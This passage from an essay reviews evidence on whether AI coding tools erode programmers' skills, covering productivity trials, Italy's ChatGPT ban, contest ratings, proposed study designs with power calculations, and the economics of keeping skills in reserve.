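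Respondents with at least five years of experience reported a much larger difference between working with and without AI than less experienced respondents did. Most of the less experienced group had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had little basis for comparison. The ratings for work without AI also rely partly on memory, which may make that work seem better than it was.

Other studies record worry about skill loss but did not ask people whether they had lost skills themselves. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2 per cent of the practitioners surveyed named skill degradation as a challenge and 73.7 per cent named over-dependence on AI tools. Respondents could have named these challenges because they had read about them or seen them in colleagues. *Coding with AI* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examined 57 YouTube videos in which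 software professionals discussed their work, and found concern about the erosion of basic problem-solving skills.

In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News and identified declining skill as one of 15 themes. They found the posts by searching for "ai slop", an insult for low-quality AI output, so they mostly gathered complaints. The posts they quote on skill are about other people, including one that describes "many in our field" letting their brains rot. None is from someone who tried to program without AI and found that they no longer could.

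### Why their own estimates may be wrong

Experienced programmers can badly misjudge how AI affects their own work, as METR's 2025 trial showed. The trial had the same basic design as the later study and covered 16 developers and 246 tasks. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports that the developers predicted AI would cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it.

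The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so its size is uncertain, but even the lower end contradicts what the developers believed. The tools have since improved, and METR thinks developers probably work faster with AI now. The trial is still good evidence about self-assessment, because the developers misjudged tasks they had just finished in projects they knew well.

Judging a change in skill is harder in most respects than judging speed. The change happens over months or years, and a programmer who always has the assistant on has no recent unaided work to compare with. The error could go either way. Someone who overestimates how fast the AI is may feel slow without it and wrongly conclude that her skills have declined. Someone else may take the assistant's good work for her own and miss a real decline, as Macnamara and colleagues expect. METR's trial measured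 beliefs about speed, not ability, so it doesn't show which error is more common. It is still a reason for caution about how both the worried and the unworried engineers at Anthropic judge their own skills.

### Bans and outages

Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began around the end of March 2023 and lasted four weeks, is the closest equivalent for programmers to the outages that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied among support agents. Three studies compared the activity of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other countries on GitHub, a site where people store code and collaborate on it.

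Three papers measured how Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT affected programmers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users released about half as much software in the first two business days of the ban, then quickly recovered. The researchers also looked for signs that people were getting round the ban with services that hide a user's location. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared the week before the ban with the week after it began, using Austria, France and Spain as controls. Experienced developers' output did not fall systematically, though they did slightly less on routine tasks. Less experienced developers were about 10 per cent more likely to be active than before. *Beyond Code* (2025) covered all four weeks of the ban and found that output was 6.4 per cent lower during it and returned to its earlier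 level afterwards.

The studies differ on how much losing ChatGPT affected developers' output, perhaps because they covered different periods and measured output differently. They provide little evidence about skill loss, because ChatGPT had been available for only about four months before the ban, which left experienced developers little time to lose skills by using it. To detect skill loss, researchers would also have to compare developers' output during the ban with their output before they had ChatGPT. The study of support agents made a similar comparison.

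Programmers use AI far more heavily now, so a similar interruption today would be more informative. In 2026, developers temporarily lost access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, but Claude Code still offered other models, so its users did not have to go back to working by hand. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares developers' work before, during and after the suspension. For the affected developers, it includes only pull requests that listed Claude as a co-author, so it leaves out any code they wrote entirely on their own.

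### Four programmers with the same score

Suppose four programmers each spend an afternoon without AI trying to fix a fault in an old payment system, and all score 50 out of 100. The score would mean something different for each of them because their histories differ.

The first learned to program in 2010 and stopped writing code by hand in 2025, so she is the one who could have lost a skill in the ordinary sense. She may have forgotten function names, become slow with a debugger, or lost the habit of planning changes before making them. Her old projects prove that she could once do this work, but they are a weak baseline. How much practice she still gets depends on how she uses AI. Someone who reads and corrects everything an agent writes still practises reading code. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) describes a developer who ran about a hundred agents at once and did not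 stop to read what they wrote, which gives up that practice as well. If the first programmer regained her old standard after a week of coding by hand, the engineer who expected the skills to return would have been right about people like her.

The second programmer began in 2023 and has always had an assistant, so most of his shortfall is skill he never acquired, as in the Trio trial. He may also have lost a smaller amount of skill. If he passed a university exam that required him to write a sorting program on paper and could not do it today, his skill has eroded, and the exam result is a baseline for that loss. One senior engineer at Anthropic made the same distinction. He said he could judge the AI's answers because he had learned the hard way, and that earlier in his career he would have needed deliberate effort to keep improving.

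The third is a database specialist who now also builds web pages, with the AI doing most of the work. At Anthropic, a backend engineer, who normally works on code that users never see, built a complex user interface this way and told the surprised designers, "I just prompted it." If payment systems are outside the specialist's field, a score of 50 may be the best she has ever managed, in which case she has lost no skill there. She resembles the consultants who could do data science only while they had ChatGPT.

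Specialists can do well when they use AI for work outside their field. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers did, though people who knew more about the subject of their task succeeded more often. In the survey of technical debt, 19 of 20 interviewees said they developed their understanding before handing over unfamiliar work, and 15 of them did so by asking the AI to explain it. A database specialist who uses AI to build web pages may still lose skill in databases if the web pages take up time she used to spend on them. An afternoon with a payment system would not reveal that loss, so she would need a test in her own field.

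The fourth programmer moved from writing code to designing systems and reviewing other people's changes. He has probably become slower at writing code, but programmers who made the same move in 2015 became slower too. Suppose he would once have scored 75 and would now score 50, and that people who moved to review before AI typically dropped 15 points over the same number of years. If he would have changed roles even without AI, only the other 10 points of his decline could be due to AI.

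However, AI may be the reason he moved, in which case all 25 points would be its indirect effect. One engineer at Anthropic estimated that at least 70 per cent of the job had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time. Most felt they were spending less time on the development tasks it covered, with the steepest decline in writing code.

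Xu and Medappa (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, measured a similar shift after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot became available. Core developers on open-source projects reviewed 6.5 per cent more code, while their output of original code fell by 19 per cent. Less experienced contributors produced more code with the assistant, and that code needed more rework to meet project standards. The extra reviewing left core developers less time to write, which explains the drop in their output better than a loss of ability would. The study did not isolate the work they did without AI, where a loss of skill would have to show up.

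The fourth programmer may also have become much better at finding weaknesses in someone else's design than he was when he wrote code all day. The payment-system test doesn't measure that skill. If his job now consists of finding such weaknesses, his employer may not mind that he has become slower at other tasks.

### No test of the same programmers before and after

No published study appears to have tested the same experienced programmers working without AI before and after a long period of heavy AI use. In an August 2026 review citing 123 sources, Michels and colleagues list evidence of skill atrophy among their findings, but note that researchers in this field have rarely gone back to check a claim after enough time has passed. Mehra and colleagues propose that coding agents are creating a new form of skill erosion, which they call underexamined.

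METR's two studies come closest to tracking experienced developers' unaided work over time, because ten of the 16 developers in the first study also took part in the second, and did some tasks without AI each time. But METR compared tasks done with and without AI during the same period, and did not compare the developers' unaided work in early 2025 with their unaided work later. In the first study, the 16 developers took 19 per cent longer with AI. In the second, the ten who returned took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

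The obvious explanation for the improvement is that the tools got better, but the developers may instead have got slower without them. That would inflate the measured benefit, as it might have in the trials of polyp detection. If a task that once took a developer 100 minutes by hand now takes 110, an 18 per cent saving brings it down to about 90 minutes, only about 10 per cent less than she used to need on her own.

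Skill erosion can't plausibly explain the whole change, because if the tools had not improved at all, the developers' unaided work would have had to slow by about 45 per cent in roughly a year. Erosion may have contributed a little, and someone could compare the unaided times in the data METR has released from both studies. The comparison would be rough, because the developers chose different tasks each time and, in the second study, held back many of the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. The ten developers who returned for the second study may also differ from the six who didn't.

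METR is considering other designs, including one that gives every developer the same task and one that assigns each developer to use AI for all of their work or none of it. It intends these to measure productivity, but repeating the same task over several years would also show whether developers' performance without AI was changing, if they did the task with AI switched off.

One project sets out to study skill loss among experienced programmers. Kevin Crowston, a professor at Syracuse University, fears that people will stop practising the tasks they give to AI, "with negative consequences for their own abilities" (Syracuse University, *iSchool Professor Awarded $50K to Study AI’s Impact on Coding Skills*, 2025). The Sloan Foundation (2025) gave his team $49,999 to pilot two studies, and the team has drawn up a three-year proposal for the National Science Foundation. The first pilot follows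 students in introductory programming courses. The second examines whether university staff and graduate students who write software keep or lose core programming skills.

The second pilot study uses the critical incident technique, in which people describe particular events from their work in detail. This is more informative than asking generally whether someone feels rusty, because a programmer has to recall an actual occasion when the assistant was unavailable or wrong. It still depends on memory and does not produce a score. Crowston's team plans to compare newly hired programmers with more experienced ones, but the two groups may have started with different skills, which is also a problem when comparing younger and older pilots. According to the Syracuse University project page, the studies are pilots and the team hopes to add professional programmers soon. The team does not appear to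 have published any results as of early December 2026.

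## How far each study separates lost skills from skills never acquired

Most of the evidence on skill loss comes from people other than experienced programmers, so it matters how much each study can establish. This depends on five features of the study's design: evidence that people had the skill beforehand, a second test of the same people, a comparison group, a check on effort, and the timing of the unaided test.

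The trial of patent lawyers that Contractor and Reyes cite has most of these features. Its registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), was to assign up to 350 patent lawyers at random to work with or without an AI drafting assistant. They would draft and correct patent sections at the start and again three months later, and expert raters would score the drafts without knowing who had used AI. According to the newsletter The Signal, 133 lawyers at 11 American firms took part. On a final test without AI, lawyers who had used the assistant scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Among senior lawyers, the difference was 0.45. Juniors who had used AI produced both more good work and more poor work than other juniors.

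| Study | Skill shown beforehand | Same people tested twice | Comparison group | Effort on the unaided test | When the test came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, Casner and colleagues | Licence, no score | No | No | Paid volunteers | While still using automation at work |
| Pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann | Licence, no score | No | Pilots with more recent practice | Told to be accurate | While still using automation at work |
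| Accountants, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Two of four had done the work | No, interviews only | No | Not applicable | 1 to 5 years after withdrawal |
| Polish doctors, Budzyń and colleagues | Three months of results | Yes | No | Not controlled | Between days with AI |
| Norwegian doctors, Pedersen and colleagues | Results before AI | Yes | No | Not controlled | After removal |
| Support agents, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Speed only | Yes | Agents without the assistant | Usual bonuses | During outages |
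| Consultants, Wiles and colleagues | No | No | Random | Unclear | After the tasks |
| Pupils, Bastani and colleagues | No | No | Random, by class | Counted towards grades | Same session |
| Fractions, second experiment, Liu and colleagues | Short pretest | Yes | Random | No reward | Within minutes |
| Logic puzzles, Wu and colleagues | Eight-minute pretest | Yes | Random | Points worth money | Within minutes |
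| Trio, Shen and Tamkin | No, new to everyone | No | Random | Flat pay | Within minutes |
| Open-source developers, METR | Years of work, no score | Some took part twice | No developers without AI | Hourly pay | While still using AI |
| Patent lawyers, Autor | Old patents, by firm | Yes | Random | Reported their time | After three months |

No study is strong on every criterion. Most studies with good evidence of people's earlier skill lack a comparison group, and most of the randomised studies tested people who had little of the relevant skill to lose. The study of support agents has both a baseline and a comparison group, but only for speed. The study of puzzle-solvers also has both, but its participants had started learning the puzzles only minutes earlier.

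The pilots and accountants have no earlier scores, so nobody can say how much of their trouble came from losing skills rather than never acquiring them. The Polish and Norwegian studies had no comparison group. Changes in patients, workload or attention could therefore explain the Polish drop, and the Norwegian doctors might have improved more without the software.

In the randomised experiments, the tool is the most likely cause of any shortfall, although low effort or missed practice could explain the lower scores on fractions. The developers in METR's study may have refused work because of lost skill, a preference for faster work, or both.

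Reviewers sometimes overlook these differences. Michels and colleagues, for example, cite the Trio trial as evidence of "skill atrophy". Tests can also miss never-skilling. Tsim and colleagues suspect it is harder to see than de-skilling, because a test for deterioration shows none in someone who was never competent.

The lawyers' result is good evidence that three months of AI use did not leave the average lawyer worse off than colleagues without it. But it can't show whether the juniors who did badly lost skills or failed to improve while others learned. The plan called for at least five patents per firm from before the AI tool, which gives a baseline for the firm but not for each lawyer.

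### A study that would separate the explanations

Gan and Gan propose a study of teams that check work with an automated tool, and Trattner describes a protocol for testing what people can do after practising with AI. Combining the two would provide most of a workable study design for programmers. Suppose a company plans to give a coding agent to 40 teams over two years.

Every programmer would first take a test without AI, before any team had the agent. The test could consist of code changes, some of them containing faults that the researchers had planted. Planting faults means that the researchers know how many there are to find. They would also need to count false alarms, since a programmer who rejects every change catches every fault. Gan and Gan combine the two counts in a standard measure of how well a person tells faulty work from sound work:

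d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound changes wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A programmer who catches 75 per cent of the faults and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound changes has a d′ of 0.67 + 1.28, or about 2.0. If she later catches only 60 per cent of the faults but flags just 4 per cent of the sound changes, her d′ is 0.25 + 1.75, again about 2.0. Her ability to recognise faults hasn't changed, but she finds fewer because she has become more reluctant to flag changes. Adenoma detection rates don't distinguish this kind of reluctance from a loss of ability.

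The researchers would then randomly choose when each team gets the agent, in what is called a stepped-wedge design. In any month, they could compare teams that have the agent with teams still waiting for it, so a reorganisation or a bad quarter would affect both groups. Gan and Gan would randomise groups of teams together, which makes it less likely that waiting programmers pick up the tool from colleagues who have it.

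Every few months, all the programmers would take another unaided test, with advance notice and payment for accuracy. Notice lets people prepare, so the test would measure what they can do after a little revision. The questions must be new each time, and Trattner recommends rotating sets of questions between people so that each set is used at more than one stage of the study. The order of aided and unaided questions also needs to be random. In a study Trattner worked on, 552 Americans checked health claims, and the AI helped with the first four questions of one test but not the last four. Accuracy in one group fell from 88.6 to 69.2 per cent, but tiredness or question order could account for part of the drop.

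Repeated testing is itself practice, so it could protect the skill the researchers want to measure. Trattner addresses this by randomizing who takes the extra test, so that the researchers can estimate its effect.

At the end, everyone would have a refresher period of perhaps two weeks, working by hand with feedback and taking daily tests. The table lists the results to expect if only one explanation applied.

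| Explanation | Against the person's own first test | Against teams still waiting | During the refresher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Lower | Lower | Recovers over days, faster than a beginner learns |
| Skill never acquired or forgone growth | Same or higher | Lower | Rises at a learner's pace |
| Lack of warm-up | Lower | Lower | Recovers within the first session |
| Low effort | Lower, but much less so with a reward | Lower, but much less so with a reward | Changes little if the reward stays the same |
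| Harder tests or a change in the company | Lower | Same | Depends on the change |

To separate low effort from lost skill, the researchers would have to vary the reward at random, because offering everyone a payment reduces low effort without measuring its effect. Real programmers will also show several of these patterns at once. One might lose some debugging skill and miss out on growth in design, which is a reason to test several skills separately.

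Gan and Gan add a training programme for randomly chosen teams. If AI harms skill by taking away practice, training that replaces that practice should prevent the decline. They warn that equal hours of training do not guarantee equal learning, so researchers would also have to measure the training's effect.

In this design, every team eventually gets the agent, so the comparison group shrinks and disappears after two years, possibly before the slowest losses show. Teams still waiting may secretly use AI, as up to a third of one control group did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots, or leave the study, as METR's developers did. A company that cannot keep some programmers away from AI for two years would need a shorter rollout, which could detect only quick losses.

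The waiting teams also keep practising by hand. Comparing AI users with them shows how much worse AI-assisted work is for skill than working by hand, but not whether it is worse than doing no programming at all. Trattner's protocol includes a second comparison group to test this, which does something unrelated. In his hypothetical example, people score 70 per cent after practising with AI, 70 after practising alone and 60 after no extra practice, which would mean that practice with AI taught as much as practice alone.

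### How many tests it takes

The Polish figures show how large such a study must be. To detect a fall from one proportion, p₁, to another, p₂, with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, a study needs about this many examinations in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Power is the chance of finding a real difference of that size, and 7.85 is the constant for these two levels. For a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, n = 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.0036, or about 820. The Polish study had 795 colonoscopies before AI and 648 after, so it was a little small even by this standard.

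The formula assumes that every examination is independent, but each doctor performs many, and a careful doctor finds more adenomas in all of her patients. If the two groups consist of different doctors, the researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examinations per doctor and ρ measures how similar each doctor's results are to one another. With 42 examinations per doctor, roughly the Polish average before AI, and an assumed ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.82. Each group then needs about 1,500 examinations by 36 doctors. That assumption is modest, equivalent to a standard deviation of about six percentage points in doctors' true detection rates.

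Testing the same doctors before and after removes the stable differences between them from the comparison. But doctors also differ in how much they change, and five of the 19 Polish doctors accounted for two thirds of the fall. More patients from the same 19 doctors would not show whether other doctors react the same way.

If the smallest decline worth detecting in programmers is from finding 70 per cent of planted faults to finding 60 per cent, the formula gives about 350 faults per group, assuming the faults are independent. If each programmer searches for 20 faults and ρ is 0.1, each group needs about 1,020 faults, or 52 programmers. If a fifth are expected to drop out, each group needs to start with 65.

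Detecting a decline in a group is much easier than detecting one in a single person. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25 for someone who catches half the faults and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound cases. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.35. A programmer who starts at that level would have to fall from catching half the faults to catching roughly a quarter before two tests could reliably show a decline.

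### What relearning shows when there is no baseline

Most programmers who use AI never took a suitable test beforehand, but they can still take one now and then practise. Fast relearning, like Edgar Swift's with typing, is a sign that they once had the skill. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus turned this into a measure in the 1880s, when he memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later learned them again. His measure, called savings, is the share of the original learning time that a person no longer needs:

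savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) ÷ time to learn

The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork explain savings by distinguishing two properties of a memory. Storage strength is how thoroughly someone has learned something, and retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now. In their theory, disuse lowers retrieval strength but not storage strength, and retrieval strength recovers faster when storage strength is high. A single test depends on retrieval strength, so two people with the same score may have learned the material to very different degrees.

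Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, both score 50 on a debugging test without AI. Ana debugged her own code for ten years before she began using an AI agent, while Ben has always had an AI assistant. Both then practise debugging without AI and take a test after each session. Suppose each session closes half of the remaining gap between Ana's score and 75, but only a tenth of Ben's.

| Practice sessions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
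|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's score | 50 | 63 | 69 | 72 | 73 | 74 |
| Ben's score | 50 | 53 | 55 | 57 | 59 | 60 |

Ana passes 70 in the third session and Ben in the sixteenth. If Ana also took 16 sessions to get from 50 to 70 when she first learned, she needed 13 fewer this time, so her savings are 81 per cent (13 ÷ 16). Nobody recorded how long she took the first time, so researchers would have to estimate it from beginners like Ben. Her curve suggests she once scored around 75 and has lost about 25 points, while most of Ben's shortfall is skill he never acquired.

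Ana might also improve faster because she is a quicker learner or because her experience with other languages helps. The researchers could check by having both people learn something equally difficult that is new to them. If Ana is five times as fast at that too, her quick recovery is weak evidence that she once had the old skill. Her gains in the first half hour may be warm-up, and the level at which she stops improving is only a rough guide to her old score, because practice could take her beyond it.

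The refresher would also test Krakauer's equation, which describes competence with a single number. Because Ana and Ben start from the same score, the equation predicts that they will improve at the same speed once neither hands over any steps. If Ana recovers faster, the model needs a second quantity, something like storage strength. Krakauer suggests a related experiment in which researchers raise and then lower the same people's access to a tool. His model predicts that people who become dependent will stay that way until access falls far below the level at which their dependence began.

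### Old hiring tests, contest ratings and old code

Programmers leave more records than most professionals, and some of these could serve as a baseline. An old hiring test is attractive because the candidate usually worked alone under a time limit. But candidates often prepare for weeks, so the score shows them at their best. Companies also choose people for their high scores, so regression to the mean would lower the average on a second attempt. Suppose the average applicant scores 60, the people hired average 80, and the correlation between two sittings of the test is 0.7. The people hired would average about 74 (60 + 0.7 × 20) on an equivalent test a week later. A company that repeated the test five years later could mistake that six-point drop for skill lost to AI.

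Contest ratings track the same people for years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* uses records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. A Codeforces rating, like a chess rating, depends on how a person ranks against other contestants, so ratings would not change if AI made everyone equally worse. The contests are unsupervised. The site banned AI in them in September 2024 but doesn't enforce the rule, so a high rating since then may partly reflect the AI's skill.

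The study could not observe who used AI, so it looked for signs of it in people's practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among people who had not reached the finals of two major in-person contests, those with stronger signs gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, roughly 6 per cent of the average gain. For those who had reached the finals, the link was weaker and not significant. The difference between the two groups was near zero for people who started before AI and largest for people who started after it. This pattern fits skills never acquired better than skills lost, and the paper itself uses "erosion" to mean skill that fails to form. But the signs measure AI use only indirectly, and finalists may differ from other users in many ways.

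The in-person finals are better tests because contestants have no access to AI. But one is for teams of three university students, so it doesn't score individuals, and the other is for school pupils. Few professional programmers have a result from either, and solving short puzzles quickly is a small part of most programming jobs.

Code written before AI tools existed is the most direct record of a programmer's earlier work, and version control systems record its author and date. A company could ask raters to compare a programmer's code from 2019 with something she writes today with AI switched off, without telling them which is which. Autor's plan uses a similar comparison between old and new patents, rated by lawyers who don't know who had AI. But finished code doesn't show how long she took, how many attempts she made, how much a reviewer corrected or whether she copied parts of it from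 a website. Her old code is good evidence that she could produce such work with the help available in 2019, but she would have less help in a test taken alone.

### Asking people whether they have lost a skill

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German university over about six months, during which daily use of AI rose from 52 to 96 per cent. The share who felt able to solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0 per cent in the first survey to 85.7 in the second and 72.7 in the third. The paper suggests that people lost confidence as they came to rely on AI.

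The samples are too small to support this, as the percentages represent 18 of 20 people in the first survey and 16 of 22 in the third. A rough calculation that treats the two as separate groups puts the true change anywhere from a fall of 40 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The groups also differed. People joined and left between surveys (21, 36 and 23 took part), and the share of students, who may have been less confident than staff from the start, rose from 43 to 61 per cent. The study had no comparison group of people who did not use AI, though one would have been hard to find there.

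Even a reliable fall in confidence would not establish a fall in skill, because people may become less confident after discovering how often they are wrong. In the third survey, 93.8 per cent of those who gave an opinion on their answer to the hardest problem thought it was right, but only 47.8 per cent of all the answers were.

Participants also attempted the same four mathematics problems in every survey, and got 75.0, 76.1 and 72.3 per cent right. But they were allowed to use ChatGPT, so these scores don't measure unaided performance. The researchers could have learned more from the same people in the same quarter of an hour by setting new problems of equal difficulty each time and banning ChatGPT.

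## What a lost skill costs, and who pays to keep it

Losing a skill does no harm while the tool stays available and works correctly. It becomes harmful when the tool fails, disappears or makes a mistake, and people need the skill to notice or fix the problem but can't relearn it in time. All of this happened at the Finnish accounting firm after managers withdrew its asset software. A programmer whose coding agent is down for an hour can usually wait, so it hardly matters how rusty she is.

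The cost of losing a skill depends on how far it has fallen and how quickly it comes back. Ana and Ben, the invented programmers who both scored 50 without AI, would do equally badly on the first day of a long outage. But Ana would regain her skill within a few practice sessions, while Ben, who never acquired it, would need many more, so the outage would cost his employer more.

When a tool makes a mistake while still running, people have no time to practice the lost skill because they don't know about the error. An outage is different because they notice it and can start relearning the same day.

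### A better checker can leave less skill in reserve

Gan and Gan built an economic model of how much skill an organisation would choose to keep. In the model, staff look for faults with an automatic checker that is sometimes unavailable. Their skill fades each period unless they do some routine work by hand, which is slow, or take training, which costs money. The organisation foresees this and chooses the amount of manual work and training that minimises the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing faults.

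The model uses d′, the measure of how well someone tells faulty work from sound work. When sources of evidence are independent, their squared values add up:

d′² = 0.25 + K + C

Here 0.25 is what people can manage without special training, K is the skill that training and practice add, and C is the checker's contribution, which falls to zero when the checker fails. In every case, the staff wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound work.

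The formula shows why a good checker makes practice less worthwhile. Suppose K is 0.48 and the organisation could raise it by 1. With a weak checker (C = 2.25), the share of faults that staff catch would rise from 53 to 64 per cent. With a strong one (C = 16), it would rise only from 99.3 to 99.5 per cent. Without any checker, the extra skill would still raise the share from 21 to 37 per cent, but the organisation gets that benefit only during interruptions.

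The table gives the results for three checkers after a long period without interruptions.

| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Skill (K) | Faults caught with checker | Faults caught when it first fails | Ten periods later, still without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

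When the strong checker fails, the staff do little better than people without special training, who would catch 12.6 per cent of faults. They recover most of the difference within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding their skill at once.

Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8 per cent of faults, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weak checker, and its total costs are lower, so it has not been careless. But during interruptions it misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent for the other.

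These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real firm. Gan and Gan chose the parameters, including a checker that is unavailable 20 per cent of the time and skill that fades by 15 per cent a period, where a period could be a week or a year. Few firms would tolerate a tool that failed so often. If interruptions were rarer, the organisation in the model would keep even less skill.

The result also assumes that skill and the checker are substitutes. Some tools produce output that only an expert can interpret, and improving such a tool could make expertise more valuable. In Gan and Gan's model, the two are always substitutes if staff are allowed to wrongly flag more than about 2.3 per cent of sound work. Under stricter limits, the result can fail when the checker is weak.

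A rule could require the organisation to keep enough skill to catch half of all faults whenever the checker fails. Organisations with the weak and medium checkers already do. For the one with the strong checker, the rule would add 0.106 to a cost of 0.701 per period, or about 15 per cent. The total, 0.807, would still be less than half the 1.835 that an organisation with the weak checker pays, so the organisation with the strong checker could afford the extra skill. Without the rule, it wouldn't keep the extra skill, because the checker fails too rarely to justify the expense.

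Instead of keeping the skill, staff could accept more false alarms during an interruption. If they flagged 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5, they would catch 50.6 per cent of faults rather than 21.5. A software company could also stop releasing changes until the checker was back, which might be cheaper than years of practice.

### Why retraining can come too late

A company may plan to retrain people if the tool ever fails. Gan and Gan show with a simple calculation why this may not be enough. Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and training that begins when the tool fails takes four periods to have any effect. A team that starts at exactly 1 has 0.9 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. To still have 1 after three periods, it must start with a level S such that

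S × 0.9³ = 1, so S = 1 ÷ 0.729 = 1.372

On the day the tool fails, the team therefore needs 37 per cent more skill than the work requires. With a ten-period delay, it would need 1 ÷ 0.9⁹, or about 2.6 times the skill the work requires. Training already under way reduces the requirement, and so does anything people relearn by working without the tool. The 10 per cent and the four periods are again invented.

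The same calculation works for staff who leave. For example, a company might need 100 senior programmers, lose 10 per cent of them a year and take five years to turn a beginner into a senior. If it stops hiring beginners, it must start again while it still has about 152 seniors (100 ÷ 0.9⁴). If it waits until it runs short, it will have to hire seniors whom other companies have trained.

### A minimum amount of practice

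Regulators sometimes set a minimum amount of practice instead of leaving the decision to the organisation. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, operators of nuclear power reactors must do the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under the direction of a qualified operator, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming normal duties.

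Operators could meet the minimum by watching a reactor run steadily for seven shifts. The rules therefore also require them to pass an operating test every year and to practise events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, on a simulator if necessary. The recent-practice rule for airline pilots requires much less.

If a programmer had to do the same hours, she would code without AI for 56 of the roughly 520 working hours in a quarter, or about 11 per cent. If an agent doubles her output, she would produce about 5 per cent less than if she used it all the time. If it multiplies her output by ten, she would produce nearly 10 per cent less. A better agent therefore increases the output lost to practice, and in Gan and Gan's model it also lowers the return on practice.

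Reactor operators also need their skills for rare emergencies that could harm many people, which most programmers don't face. A minimum of this kind would be easier to justify for people who maintain payment systems or medical software. Gan and Gan would set it by how many faults people must be able to catch, rather than by hours.

### Who pays

In the model's main example, the organisation bears all the harm from the faults it misses, but at most firms customers and the public bear some of it. If the organisation with the medium checker bore only 30 per cent of the harm, it would let skill fall from 2.46 to 0.57, and its staff would catch 23 per cent of faults, instead of 50 per cent, when the checker first failed. Legal liability can give a firm more reason to maintain skills, but even a firm that bears all the harm may choose to keep little skill in reserve.

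Firms also pay for skills they may not get to keep. Suppose it costs a firm $50,000 to train a junior programmer, including the time senior colleagues spend reviewing her work, and she then produces $20,000 a year more than her salary. The firm gets its money back in two and a half years. A rival that trained nobody could offer her $15,000 a year more and still make $5,000 a year from her. If the first firm matched the offer, it would need ten years to recover its costs. Every firm would therefore prefer to hire people whom others have trained, but if they all did, there would soon be no trained people to hire.

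In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker argued that workers would pay for this kind of general training themselves by accepting low wages while they learned. Juniors have also offset the cost of their training by doing routine work that seniors didn't want to do. If an AI agent does that work for a few dollars, employers have less reason to take on a junior, even at a low wage.

Firms can have reason to train workers who may leave. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models two identical firms that can keep workers engaged in tasks the AI could do. This lowers output now but builds skill for when the AI fails. Workers in the model care about how their skills will develop, so a firm that offers more practice attracts more of them, even though it can't keep all the skill it builds. A more capable AI can strengthen this effect because workers can learn more from it. The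 model suggests firms might compete for ambitious juniors by offering work they can learn from, but it doesn't show how many do.

### Fewer young developers

Employers have been hiring fewer young people for the kinds of work that AI does well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed the records of a large US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10), up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable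 gap. The gap among young people came from less hiring rather than more departures.

Software developers follow the same pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month, shows large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for those slightly older and growth among the rest. Seldo (2026) writes in *A proposal*, a blog post about hiring junior engineers, that the youngest group has shrunk by nearly 20 per cent since late 2022. Seldo also relays a figure from Anthropic, where juniors' share of newly hired engineers has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent since 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, says the company hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*.

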